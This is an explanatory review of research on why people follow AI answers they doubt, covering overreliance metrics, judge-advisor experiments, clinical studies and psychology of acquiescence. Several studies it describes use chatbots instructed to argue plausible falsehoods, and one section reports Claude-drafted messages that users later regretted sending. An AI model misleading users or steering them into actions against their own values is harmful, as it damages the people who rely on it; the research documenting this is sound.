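# When people doubt an AI's answer and follow it anyway

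## What it means to doubt an answer and still follow it

People sometimes suspect that an AI system's answer is wrong and follow it anyway. Chatbots built on large language models (LLMs, programs that generate text a fragment at a time) write their mistakes as fluently as their correct answers, so much depends on whether readers notice a mistake and whether they then do anything about it. Researchers have many measurements of people following wrong answers, but fairly few of what those people thought of the answers at the time.

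Suppose a traveller is planning a weekend in Copenhagen. A chatbot gives her a museum's Monday opening hours, but she half remembers that the museum is closed on Mondays. She could check the museum's website, or move the visit to Sunday without checking. Instead, she copies the hours into her itinerary.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded something close to this. They logged the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people working with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to give plausible falsehoods. One task was to rank 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, and the chatbot falsely claimed, for example, that matches are crucial on the moon because oxygen is limited there. Nine participants showed a pattern that appeared only among people who relied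 heavily on the chatbot: a long pause, some typing and deleting, and then a follow-up question such as "But there is no air on the moon?" They then adopted its ranking. Liu and colleagues call this metacognitive monitoring without control, meaning that people sense a problem in their own thinking but do not act on it. But they inferred the doubt from behaviour and from what participants wrote afterwards, and one participant wrote that the chatbot "convinced me". Someone who has been convinced is no longer doubting the answer when she hands it in.

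### From the answer to the action

Things can go wrong at several points between an AI's answer and a person's decision. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes three of them in a review of experiments on false but plausible chatbot output. Scepticism is recognising that a response may be inaccurate or may need checking. Verification is checking it against another source, which a person may attempt without succeeding. Reliance is whether the response affects the decision. A traveller who doubts the museum opening hours a chatbot gave her may never look them up. She may look them up on an outdated page and be reassured, or she may drop the museum on a hunch without checking.

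Users can doubt an answer because it is inconsistent or conflicts with something they know. They can also doubt it because of the kind of content it contains, if they have learned that chatbots tend to get prices or citations wrong. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that varied the kind of content to test whether users' scrutiny changed, so this second explanation is still a conjecture.

Checking an answer does not prove that the person doubts it. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) argues for checking chatbot answers routinely, the way a careful person rereads a contract from a solicitor she trusts. How easy it is to check also matters. A chatbot user can usually cross-check a fact in a minute, but with many professional decision-support systems an independent check is practically impossible at the moment of decision.

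The review's main finding is a gap in what researchers have recorded. All 18 studies in its table examine reliance, six examine verification and two examine scepticism, but none examines both scepticism and verification. Even these counts overstate the evidence, because an entry means only that a study bears on the concept, and few studies measured scepticism directly. Researchers usually add something that should make people sceptical, such as a warning, and then check whether they adopt fewer wrong answers. If they do not, the final answers cannot show whether the warning failed to raise doubt or people had doubts but did not act on them.

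### Trust, surrender and deference

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system or one of its answers is dependable, while reliance is behaviour. The two often go together, but not always. In the interviews and think-aloud sessions behind *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they distrusted AI because of its hallucinations, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics. They still relied on it heavily because it was available at any hour and nobody would judge them for a mistake. They trusted human experts more but often avoided asking them. Researchers mostly measure trust by questionnaire, but Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, conclude from a review of 22 studies that researchers cannot tell from trust scores whether people rely on the right advice. A questionnaire about the system is also a poor measure of doubt about a particular answer,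 since someone can think highly of a chatbot and still doubt one thing it says.

Automation bias, an older idea from research on people who work with automated aids, is the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for evidence and one's own weighing of it. It can lead to an error of omission, in which an operator misses a problem because the aid raised no alarm, or an error of commission, in which the operator follows wrong advice although contrary evidence is available. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that overreliance, or following a wrong AI answer, is commonly an error of commission and typically unintentional. "Unintentional" fits someone who never noticed the contrary evidence better than someone who noticed it, worried about it and followed the answer anyway.

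The person who never noticed may be a case of cognitive surrender. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and treating it as one's own judgement. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a defined task, as with a calculator, but keeps thinking about the whole problem. A traveller who had surrendered would have copied the hours without thinking about Mondays. The difference between surrendering and following an answer despite doubt is clear in theory but hard to detect in data. Shaw and Nave infer surrender largely from how participants' accuracy rose and fell with the chatbot's, and a participant who doubted a wrong answer but followed it anyway would add to the same pattern.

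Following an answer despite doubting it can also be sensible. Suppose a user thinks the chatbot has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong, and her own best alternative has a 30 per cent chance of being right. Despite her considerable doubt, she should follow the chatbot, because its answer has a 60 per cent chance of being correct. This reasoned deference differs from what the psychologist Jane Risen calls acquiescence, in which a person recognises that a judgement is wrong but acts on it anyway. The two can't be told apart from a record of final answers. Liu and colleagues similarly criticise outcome measures for lumping together "active rational reliance" and "passive blind compliance".

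### One rate, several problems

A small invented example shows how much a single figure can hide. A chatbot gives a user 100 wrong answers. She doubts 60 of them and overrides 24, all from among the ones she doubted. She follows the remaining 76, and of these she follows 36 despite a doubt and 40 without any. Her overreliance rate is 76 per cent. Two quite different users could have the same rate:

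| User | Wrong answers doubted | Overridden | Followed despite doubt | Followed without doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user above | 60 | 24 | 36 | 40 |
| Rarely doubts, always acts on it | 24 | 24 | 0 | 76 |
| Always doubts, rarely acts on it | 100 | 24 | 76 | 0 |

The second user needs help seeing errors, for example a mark on the shaky parts of an answer. That mark is useless to the third user, who already suspects everything and may instead lack a quick way to check the answer or the standing to disagree with it.

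The first user has some of both problems. Of every 100 wrong answers, she doubts 60 and acts on 40 per cent of those doubts, so she overrides 24 (60 × 0.4) and follows 76. If better cues led her to doubt 90 and she still acted on 40 per cent of her doubts, she would override 36 and follow 64. If she still doubted 60 but acted on 80 per cent of her doubts, she would override 48 and follow 52. An experimenter who knows only that she follows 76 per cent of wrong answers has no basis for choosing between these remedies.

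### How experiments measure following and overriding

Most experiments on AI advice borrow the judge-advisor design from research on advice between people. The participant, as judge, answers a question alone, sees the advisor's answer, then gives a final one. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 took the participant's own answer first. This step is needed because agreement is weak evidence of reliance. As Ibrahim and colleagues point out, someone whose final answer matches the AI's may have had that answer in mind all along. With a first answer recorded, researchers can count how often people switch to the advice. For numerical answers, they can also compute the "weight of advice", the fraction of the distance between the first answer and the advice that a person moves. A participant who guesses 100, sees 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of 0.5.

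Each final answer then falls into one of four boxes.

| | The AI's answer is correct | The AI's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **User follows it** | Correct adherence | Overreliance |
| **User overrides it** | Needless override, or underreliance | Corrective override |

Some researchers count only cases in which the person's first answer differs from the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), for example, counts over-reliance only when a person starts out right and switches to wrong advice. This excludes cases in which the person and the AI independently made the same mistake. A corrective override guarantees a correct decision only when there are two options. With more, a user can reject one wrong answer and choose another.

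A high rate of corrective overrides may mean that a user is good at spotting errors, or that she rejects a lot of advice of every kind. These are separate qualities, discrimination and readiness to override, and researchers pull them apart with a measure from the psychology of perception:

d′ = z(share of wrong advice overridden) − z(share of correct advice overridden)

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50 per cent becomes 0, 16 per cent becomes about −1 and 84 per cent becomes about +1. If a user overrides wrong and correct advice equally often, d′ is 0. If she overrides half of the wrong advice and 16 per cent of the correct advice, d′ is about 1.

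Suppose the first user in the table also receives 100 correct answers, doubts 20 of them and overrides 8. Her d′ is z(0.24) − z(0.08), about 0.70. The same formula applied to her doubts gives z(0.60) − z(0.20), about 1.09. Her doubts therefore distinguish wrong answers from correct ones better than her decisions do, so her decisions don't use all the information in her doubts. If she acted on 80 per cent of her doubts, she would override 48 wrong answers and 16 correct ones, and her d′ would rise to 0.94. If a blanket warning led her to override 48 wrong answers and 24 correct ones, she would catch as many errors, but her d′ would be 0.66, slightly below the original 0.70.

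Something like the effect of the blanket warning appears in real data. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right on 75 per cent of trials. Under one condition, participants overrode 43.8 per cent of the wrong advice and 32.2 per cent of the correct advice; under another, the figures were 35.4 and 22.6 per cent. The conditions differed mainly in how readily participants overrode the AI, since d′, a measure of how well they told wrong advice from correct advice, works out at about 0.31 for the first and 0.38 for the second. Counting only the errors caught would make the first group look more vigilant. Across the whole experiment, about two thirds of overrides rejected correct advice.

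Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied the measure to ten datasets, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews. They start from the shares of advice that people follow, which gives the same d′, and add a second number for the general tendency to accept or reject:

c = −½ [z(share of correct advice followed) + z(share of wrong advice followed)]

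A positive c means that a person leans towards rejecting advice, so c measures readiness to override. When participants' own judgement conflicted with the AI's, they adopted correct advice in only 34 per cent of cases and rejected wrong advice in 80 per cent. These averages give a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly 0.6, which means that participants were poor at telling correct advice from wrong and strongly inclined to keep their first answer.

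Participants would have been right more often if they had always followed the AI when it disagreed with them, even when they doubted it. In every 100 cases, the AI disagreed with the person about 34 times, and it was right in about 21 of those and wrong in about 13. Participants ended up correct in only 17 or 18 of the 34, whereas always yielding would have made them correct in 21. The AI was right 77 per cent of the time in these datasets, and under Berger and colleagues' model, people should instead keep their own answer where they are more accurate than the AI. Still, the result is a fairly strong reason not to treat every override as a success.

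Neither d′ nor the judge-advisor design measures doubt on its own. A judge who sees a contrary answer may immediately decide that her own was wrong and switch without doubting the AI at all. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the design also fits ordinary chat poorly, because people ask, rephrase and borrow piecemeal, and there may be no single moment at which they accept or reject anything. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that chat logs record what users type next but omit most of their private beliefs and later decisions. To find people who follow advice despite doubting it, an experimenter has to ask what they think of the advice after they see it and before they decide, but asking may change their behaviour. When Liu and colleagues tried having participants think aloud in pilot tests, people fell silent if nobody supervised them, and supervision added to their mental load.

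## Experiments that measured both doubt and compliance

Several research groups have asked people to rate an AI's advice and separately recorded whether they followed it. The results are fairly consistent. People rate wrong advice lower than correct advice but still follow much of the wrong advice. This doesn't establish that they followed advice they doubted at the time, because some of the ratings concern the adviser in general, others come after the decision, and an average can't show whether the people who doubted the advice were the same people who followed it.

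### An adviser rated 2.5 out of 7

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had 123 psychology students answer 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and say how sure they were of each answer. The students then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The researchers had instructed the adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, to argue for an assigned answer, right or wrong. In the first four conversations it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. The students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The fifth conversation was about a question the student had been very unsure of, and the adviser always disagreed with the student.

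Among students whose adviser had been wrong four times out of four, 61 per cent ended up with its answer in the fifth conversation. In a closing survey, the same group rated their likelihood of following its recommendations in a real situation at an average of 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Jones and colleagues conclude that evidence about an adviser often affects people's explicit judgements without affecting their behaviour.

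The two figures are weaker evidence than they seem that students ignored their doubts. The students gave the rating after the fifth conversation, when they also knew whether the fifth piece of advice had been right. That advice was right about half the time by design, so the 61 per cent includes people who gave up a wrong answer for a correct one. The students were also unsure of their first answers to the fifth question. Their confidence averaged 21 per cent on a scale where 0 is a pure guess, and Jones and colleagues calculate that about 40 per cent of people that unsure would have switched by chance.

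The confidence that students reported after each conversation is a better measure of their doubt about the particular answer. On the fifth question it averaged 76 per cent. That average covers all three groups and includes students who kept their first answer, so it does not show how sure the 61 per cent were. Still, it suggests that many of those who switched found the adviser's argument convincing, even if they thought badly of the adviser.

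Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment with 128 students who received no feedback. In a later version, they recruited 263 decision-makers online and gave them either GPT-5 or another participant as the adviser. They restored the feedback, and for the fifth conversation they chose questions people had felt sure about. The adviser was again right about half the time in that conversation.

| Experiment and adviser | Correct advice in first four conversations | Rating of how often it was wrong (1–7) | Would follow it in a real situation (1–7) | Followed in fifth conversation |
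|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, AI, feedback | 4 of 4 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 95% |
| Students, AI, feedback | 2 of 4 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 80% |
| Students, AI, feedback | 0 of 4 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 61% |
| Students, AI, no feedback | 4 of 4 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 90% |
| Students, AI, no feedback | 2 of 4 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 88% |
| Students, AI, no feedback | 0 of 4 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 89% |
| Online, AI, feedback | 4 of 4 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 90% |
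| Online, AI, feedback | 2 of 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 55% |
| Online, person, feedback | 4 of 4 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 51% |
| Online, person, feedback | 2 of 4 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 45% |

The rows without feedback are arguably better evidence than the headline figures that people can notice errors without acting on them. Students who received no feedback judged that advisers with a poor record had been wrong more often than good ones (4.0 against 3.0), but followed both at almost the same rate. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students had a latent awareness of the adviser's unreliability, too weak to change what they did. They also offer a more mundane explanation, that students based their ratings partly on how often they had followed the adviser.

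Students had often rejected the wrong advice. In the first four conversations, when the adviser contradicted them on questions where they felt sure of themselves, they followed the always-wrong adviser 53 per cent of the time and the always-right one 83 per cent. So they did resist wrong advice when they had some knowledge to set against it, but they didn't apply that lesson to a fifth question they knew hardly anything about.

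Another experiment gave 420 students much more reason to reject the advice. In the fifth conversation, the adviser argued against the correct answer that the student was most confident in, so every switch was overreliance. Without feedback, 48 per cent of students switched to the adviser's answer, even though the adviser had been wrong every time. Among students who received feedback showing the adviser's failures, only 21 per cent switched, a rate that the researchers could not reliably distinguish from chance.

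People also sometimes follow human advisers they distrust. In the online experiment, the mismatch between ratings and decisions was clearer with human advisers than with GPT-5. Participants noticed that a person who had been right only half the time made more mistakes, but they followed that person nearly as often as one who had always been right. When GPT-5 was the adviser, participants' decisions changed along with their ratings. The comparison is imperfect because Jones and colleagues did not tell participants who was advising them, and about half of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI. The human advisers also wrote much shorter messages and often knew little about the question they had to argue.

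### Clinicians who accepted half of the wrong advice

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, had 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses, review 21 short fictional cases, each with an LLM-generated diagnosis and recommendation. Ten of the recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong. The clinicians accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent they found it and how likely they were to act on it. The researchers averaged these three ratings into a trust score. After each case, the clinicians learned whether the recommendation was correct and gained or lost ten points.

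The clinicians accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748). Their trust scores were 0.77 points lower for wrong recommendations than for correct ones, after the researchers adjusted for how difficult the case seemed and several other factors. From these figures alone, the clinicians seem to have sensed the errors and accepted the recommendations anyway.

But acceptance fell along with trust. The clinicians accepted 84 per cent of the correct recommendations and 50 per cent of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 1. Their trust scores separated correct from wrong recommendations by only about 0.4 standard deviations. This comparison is rough, because the trust figure is adjusted for other factors and d′ is not. Even so, it gives no reason to think that the clinicians' opinions of the advice were better than their decisions. (The researchers counted 50 decisions that timed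 out as rejections. Leaving those out raises acceptance of wrong recommendations to 52 per cent and barely changes d′.)

The gap in average trust could arise even if no clinician accepted advice she doubted. Suppose clinicians trusted every recommendation they accepted, scoring it 5.3, and distrusted every one they rejected, scoring it 3.0, whether or not it was correct. Correct recommendations, with 84 per cent accepted, would average about 4.93. Wrong ones, with half accepted, would average about 4.15. The difference is about 0.78, close to the 0.77 found in the experiment.

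A different group of clinicians, half of whom accepted wrong advice while giving it low trust scores, could produce the same averages. Telling these possibilities apart would require the trust scores for the 374 wrong recommendations that clinicians accepted. Choudhury and colleagues recorded trust and acceptance for each case but did not test whether one led to the other. They state that their results do not establish that individual clinicians recognised errors before accepting them.

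Even the individual scores would need careful reading. The accept-or-reject question came before the trust questions on the same screen, and someone who has just accepted a recommendation may rate it more highly to be consistent. One of the three ratings, the likelihood of acting, also nearly restates the decision. A clinician who distrusted a recommendation but meant to act on it would rate trust low and likelihood of acting high, and averaging the two ratings hides this evidence of compliance despite doubt.

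The correct and wrong recommendations were also for different cases, shown in a fixed order, so part of the gap in trust may come from the cases rather than the errors. The clinicians may have had little basis for confidently rejecting a recommendation, since most of them do not ordinarily make such diagnoses alone.

### Earlier experiments

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) accounted for differences between cases by choosing at random which ones came with wrong advice. They showed eight chest X-rays to 265 physicians, 138 of them radiologists and the rest in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with findings and a diagnosis, correct for six cases and wrong for two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half of the experiment's versions attributed it to an AI model and half to an experienced radiologist. Physicians rated the advice, gave their own diagnosis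 and said how confident they were in that diagnosis.

Radiologists rated wrong advice one point lower than correct advice on a seven-point scale, and the other physicians rated it 0.4 points lower, but many in both groups still followed it. Among radiologists, 28 per cent accepted the wrong diagnosis in both cases and 28 per cent rejected it in both. Among the other physicians, 42 per cent accepted both and 17 per cent rejected both. The rest must have accepted one of the two, so radiologists followed about half of the wrong advice and the other physicians followed about 62 per cent.

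As with the clinicians' trust scores, the lower average ratings may come largely from the physicians who rejected the advice. Physicians' confidence in their diagnoses is more telling, and it was lower when the diagnoses were wrong. Gaube and colleagues infer that physicians who relied on wrong advice often had some doubt already, and suggest that tools displaying their own uncertainty could help in such cases. But the comparison also includes diagnoses that were wrong because a physician rejected correct advice. Low confidence may also reflect a difficult X-ray more than doubt about the advice.

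Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower if they believed it came from an AI, but their diagnoses were no more or less accurate. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings was too small to affect decisions, or that radiologists said what they thought was expected of them. A radiologist also can't use general reservations about AI to work out which of eight diagnoses is wrong.

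Schmitt, Wambsganss and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Trust Reliance Paradox?*, found a similar pattern in an experiment with 156 people, who trusted an algorithm's advice less when it was incorrect but still adapted their answers to it. Telling people how accurate the system was increased their trust and reliance when its advice was incorrect, and reduced both when it was correct. Schmitt and colleagues call the gap between stated trust and behaviour paradoxical, but the two can be consistent, because a person who trusts some advice less may still trust it enough to revise her answer.

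Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, came closer to measuring a conflict between judgement and action. Participants' pay depended on their choices in a version of the trust game, in which a player decides whether to entrust money to someone who may not return it. Knowing that advice came from an AI led people to follow it even when it contradicted both the available information and their own assessment. This often cost them money and also harmed third parties. In the student thesis *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (2026), which used a simplified version of the game, participants took advice from ChatGPT about as often as advice from another participant, so it is uncertain whether labelling advice as AI makes people more likely to follow it.

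A player who hands over money against her own assessment has done more than state an opinion. In the X-ray experiment, by contrast, physicians followed the advice by answering yes when asked whether they agreed with the diagnosis, and the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments followed it by choosing it as their answer to a quiz question. In both cases people acted by stating a belief, so anyone who privately disbelieved the advice but would have acted on it had no way to show this. It is unclear, though, whether the player still held her own assessment after seeing the advice or had concluded that the AI knew better.

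### Regret in real conversations

Outside the laboratory, some users later say they should have trusted themselves. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment, in which a conversation leaves a person with less accurate beliefs, or with value judgements or actions that do not fit her values. To protect privacy, they used language models to classify and summarise the conversations.

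The researchers found signs in about 270 conversations (0.018 per cent) that users had acted against their own values. In one group of about 50, users sent romantic interests, former partners and relatives messages that Claude had drafted or helped to word. Many then expressed regret, with phrases such as "I should have listened to my own intuition" and "it wasn't me" (illustrations from the models' summaries, not exact quotations). Some users had been blocked or rejected, and others had made a family conflict worse.

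A user who writes that she should have listened to her intuition may not have doubted the AI's answer at the time, because she is writing after the message went wrong. She may have hesitated before sending it. She may have felt only the slight unease that goes with most difficult messages, which now looks like a warning because the result was bad. Or she may have felt fine and be misremembering in hindsight. Since doubt is a judgement made before the outcome is known, evidence of it has to come from before the outcome.

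The outcome also affects who writes back. Someone who felt uneasy about a draft, sent it and got a warm reply has little reason to return and tell Claude the worry was unfounded, so regretful messages can't show how often such intuitions are right. They also understate how common regret is, because Sharma and colleagues could detect it only if users expressed it in the same conversation, and many people who regret following a chatbot presumably never tell it.

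Transcripts could contain better evidence, such as a user objecting that a draft doesn't sound like her and then sending it unchanged. Sharma and colleagues found that pushback was relatively rare in conversations where users handed over personal decisions or messages, though more common there than where users sought moral verdicts or confirmation of their beliefs. They did not report whether the users who pushed back were the ones who later felt regret. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, users actively ask for these messages and verdicts and usually accept them with minimal pushback.

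Users can rate Claude's responses with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with the potential to disempower the user got more approval than average, but approval was below average where there were signs that users had acted on Claude's words in ways that did not fit their values. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if many of these users were content at first and became unhappy when they saw the consequences. However, the ratings come from different conversations and from users who chose to give feedback, so they do not show whether any individual user went from approval to regret.

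### What a decisive experiment would record

Asking people about an AI's answer just before they act on it might change what they do. Psychologists call this the question-behaviour effect. Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning trust in AI research*, tested for it with 149 people who classified patterns of geometric shapes with help from an AI. Some filled in a trust questionnaire before the first block of tasks and others before the second, and the questionnaire was either short or long. Neither its timing nor its length affected how often people agreed with the AI or how long they took.

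This is mildly reassuring, but the questionnaire came before a whole block of tasks. Asking "How likely is it that this answer is wrong?" just before a decision is a much more pointed hint. Schrills and colleagues also found that trust scores correlated only weakly with how much people depended on the AI, while dependence did match the reliability the researchers had told them to expect.

A better experiment would start like the judge-advisor design, with the participant giving her own answer and then seeing the AI's. Next, she would estimate the chance that each answer is right. Researchers need both estimates because she could doubt the AI's answer and still reasonably follow it if she doubted her own more. They could pay her more for accurate estimates, to discourage careless or face-saving ones. After giving the estimates, she would make a decision with its own consequences, such as placing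 a bet or choosing a treatment for a simulated patient. If she gave the AI's answer a 30 per cent chance of being right and her own 60 per cent, but followed the AI anyway, she would have acted against her own stated judgement.

| Chance she gives the AI's answer | Chance she gives her own answer | Her decision | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | Follows the AI | Persuaded, with little doubt |
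| 55% | 30% | Follows the AI | Doubtful, but deferring for a good reason |
| 30% | 60% | Follows the AI | Acting against her own judgement |
| 30% | 60% | Overrides the AI | Acting on her doubt |

The third row is acquiescence in Risen's sense, provided that both outcomes matter equally to the participant. If overriding the AI would expose her to blame or take another hour of work, she might follow an answer she thinks is probably wrong and still be acting in her own interest. The experimenter would therefore need to hold these consequences constant or measure them. Briefly asking her after the decision why she followed the answer would help with cases that the probabilities leave unclear, but it could not replace the probabilities, because people can invent reasons afterwards.

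Some randomly chosen participants should make the same decisions without stating any probabilities. If 30 per cent of them override wrong answers and 45 per cent of the other participants do, asking for probabilities has raised the rate by 15 percentage points. The AI's answer to each question should also be randomly varied, so that it is right for some participants and wrong for others. Otherwise researchers could mistake the difficulty of a question for something suspicious in the answer. Participants should be able to look things up, and the software should log whether they do, so that researchers can tell a person who was misled by her check from one who never checked.

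Experimental sessions should probably be short. *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* compares study designs and reports signs that common ones favour overreliance, possibly because a long series of similar tasks makes people complacent. After judging 20 cases in a row, someone may ignore a doubt that she would have acted on if the case had been her only one.

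## Why a doubt may not lead to an override

Psychologists often describe reasoning as the work of two systems, a fast one that supplies intuitive answers and a slower one that can correct them. Many versions of this theory assume that a person who detects an error will correct it. In *Believing What We Do Not Believe*, Risen (2016) argued that smart, educated adults act on superstitious beliefs even while recognising that those beliefs make no sense. She called this acquiescence, and concluded that detecting an error and correcting it are separate processes.

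If the same is true of people using AI, they may follow a wrong answer even when a warning helps them notice that it is wrong.

### Four bets against the odds

To demonstrate acquiescence, Walco and Risen (2017), in *The Empirical Case for Acquiescing to Intuition*, looked for people who had a faulty intuition, acknowledged that it was irrational, and followed it anyway. Following it also lowered their chance of winning, so they could not be using it merely to break a tie.

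In the first experiment, 201 people could win $3 by drawing a red marble. One tray held 10 red marbles out of 100, and the other held one out of nine. The small tray offers slightly better odds (11 per cent against 10), but ten winning marbles can feel like a better chance than one. A control group chose between a tray with one red marble in ten and a tray with one in nine. More people had a gut feeling in favour of the larger tray when it held ten red marbles than when it held one. But among the 190 people who said the small tray was the rational choice, the two groups' choices did not differ reliably (p = 0.16), so Walco and Risen treat this result as only suggestive.

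The other experiments gave clearer results. In one with 150 people, some participants guessed which of three envelopes contained $5 and wrote their name on it. The experimenter then offered to swap it for both of the other envelopes, which would double their chance of winning to two thirds. A control group chose between one randomly selected envelope and the other two. Among the 118 people who recognised that two envelopes were the better bet, those who had put their name on one were more likely than the control group to settle for a single envelope, which cost them $1.67 on average.

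In another experiment, 197 people played blackjack. In one hand, they held 13 against a dealer's 4. Most players feel they should take another card here, but the odds are better if they stand. Even players who correctly said they should stand often took a card, and did so far more often than in a comparison hand where intuition and the odds agreed.

The last experiment was about American football. A team protecting a late lead has one remaining attempt to gain 4 yards, and can either make the attempt or punt, which means kicking the ball away to safety. Participants saw figures showing that the team was more likely to win if it made the attempt. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Intuition May Overpower Probability in Decision Making*, 81 of the 205 participants felt that punting was better while recognising that the figures favoured the attempt. Over half of the 81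 punted, or about a fifth of the 205. Across the experiments, between 30 per cent and just over half of the participants with faulty intuitions acquiesced.

A participant may say that making the attempt is rational without quite believing that this is true of the particular game. Walco suggests that people are more likely to acquiesce when they can rationalise like this, accepting that something is true in general but treating the current case as special. *Moderators of Acquiescing to Intuition* reports four more studies in which participants acquiesced, but how often they did so depended on the task and on how reflective they were.

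### From one's own intuition to a machine's advice

Walco and Risen's participants could say which option was worse and still choose it, against their own interests and without pressure from anyone. AI users can presumably do the same, and they have similar opportunities to rationalise. The traveller planning her weekend in Copenhagen might know that chatbots often get opening hours wrong but decide that the hours she was given look too specific to be invented.

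However, the tempting answer in these experiments was the participant's own, and people like to rely on themselves. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) had people choose whether to be paid if they answered a quiz question correctly or if a partner answered a different question correctly. Participants bet on themselves 20 per cent more often than they would have if they had accurate beliefs and cared only about the money. On average, they were willing to give up 8 to 15 per cent of their expected earnings for control. If people feel the same way about an AI partner, this preference should make them override it too often, as they did in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets.

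Walco and Risen's participants also had the odds in front of them, whereas a user who doubts a chatbot often has only a hunch to set against a precise and fluent answer. Following the chatbot may then look like the rational choice. Inbar, Cone and Gilovich found in six studies that people prefer to decide by reason when a choice seems complex, precise or open to objective evaluation. Some users may therefore suppress a sound doubt because it feels like intuition. That would be nearly the reverse of the football experiment, where people suppressed the statistics.

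### No better answer, or no confidence in one

To override an AI, a user needs another answer to use instead. Suppose an AI picks one of four options, and the user thinks its answer has only a 40 per cent chance of being right. If she has no idea which of the other three is correct, each has a 20 per cent chance, so she should follow the AI's answer even though she thinks it is probably wrong. Picking another option at random would be better only if the AI's answer had less than a 25 per cent chance. Sometimes she can avoid choosing, as the traveller can by skipping the museum, but a doctor with a sick patient usually has to do something.

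Users who have their own answer may not trust it. Florian Kücking, who studied wrong AI advice in a diagnostic task, notes that earlier research identified self-confidence, trust and task difficulty as key influences on automation bias. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* gives the reasons trainee radiologists reported for revising their readings of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the category they had assigned, some said the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and a similar number said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. When they changed only their confidence level, the main reason was trust in the AI.

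More experienced people should be better at noticing errors and have better answers of their own. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
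|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than the others but still misclassified more than half of the mammograms shown with one. The table does not show how well any of the radiologists would have done unaided, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the wrong suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues also made the AI's errors far more common than they are in clinical systems, and the readings had no consequences for patients.

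In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI falsely flagged an aneurysm, inexperienced readers gave the all-clear in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers gave the all-clear 19 times either way. The numbers are small, but they fit the pattern among radiologists, as do the results in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, where incorrect AI feedback on X-rays reduced accuracy by 4.8 percentage points among all participants and by 9.6 among students.

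Experience doesn't reliably protect people, though. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation (2010)*, a review of research on automated aids, found complacency in both novices and experts and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a study in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation had failed to flag. Knowing about AI's weaknesses may not be enough either. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given erroneous chatbot advice still reasoned less accurately than those given error-free advice. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course helped.

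None of these experiments shows whether experts resist wrong advice because they doubt it more often or because they are more willing to act on their doubts.

### The cost of checking

Users can sometimes settle a doubt by checking the AI's answer, but checking takes time and effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh this time and effort against the benefit of getting the answer right. They tested the idea in five studies with 731 people recruited online, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. People working alone in pilot tests were about as accurate, at 83.5 per cent.

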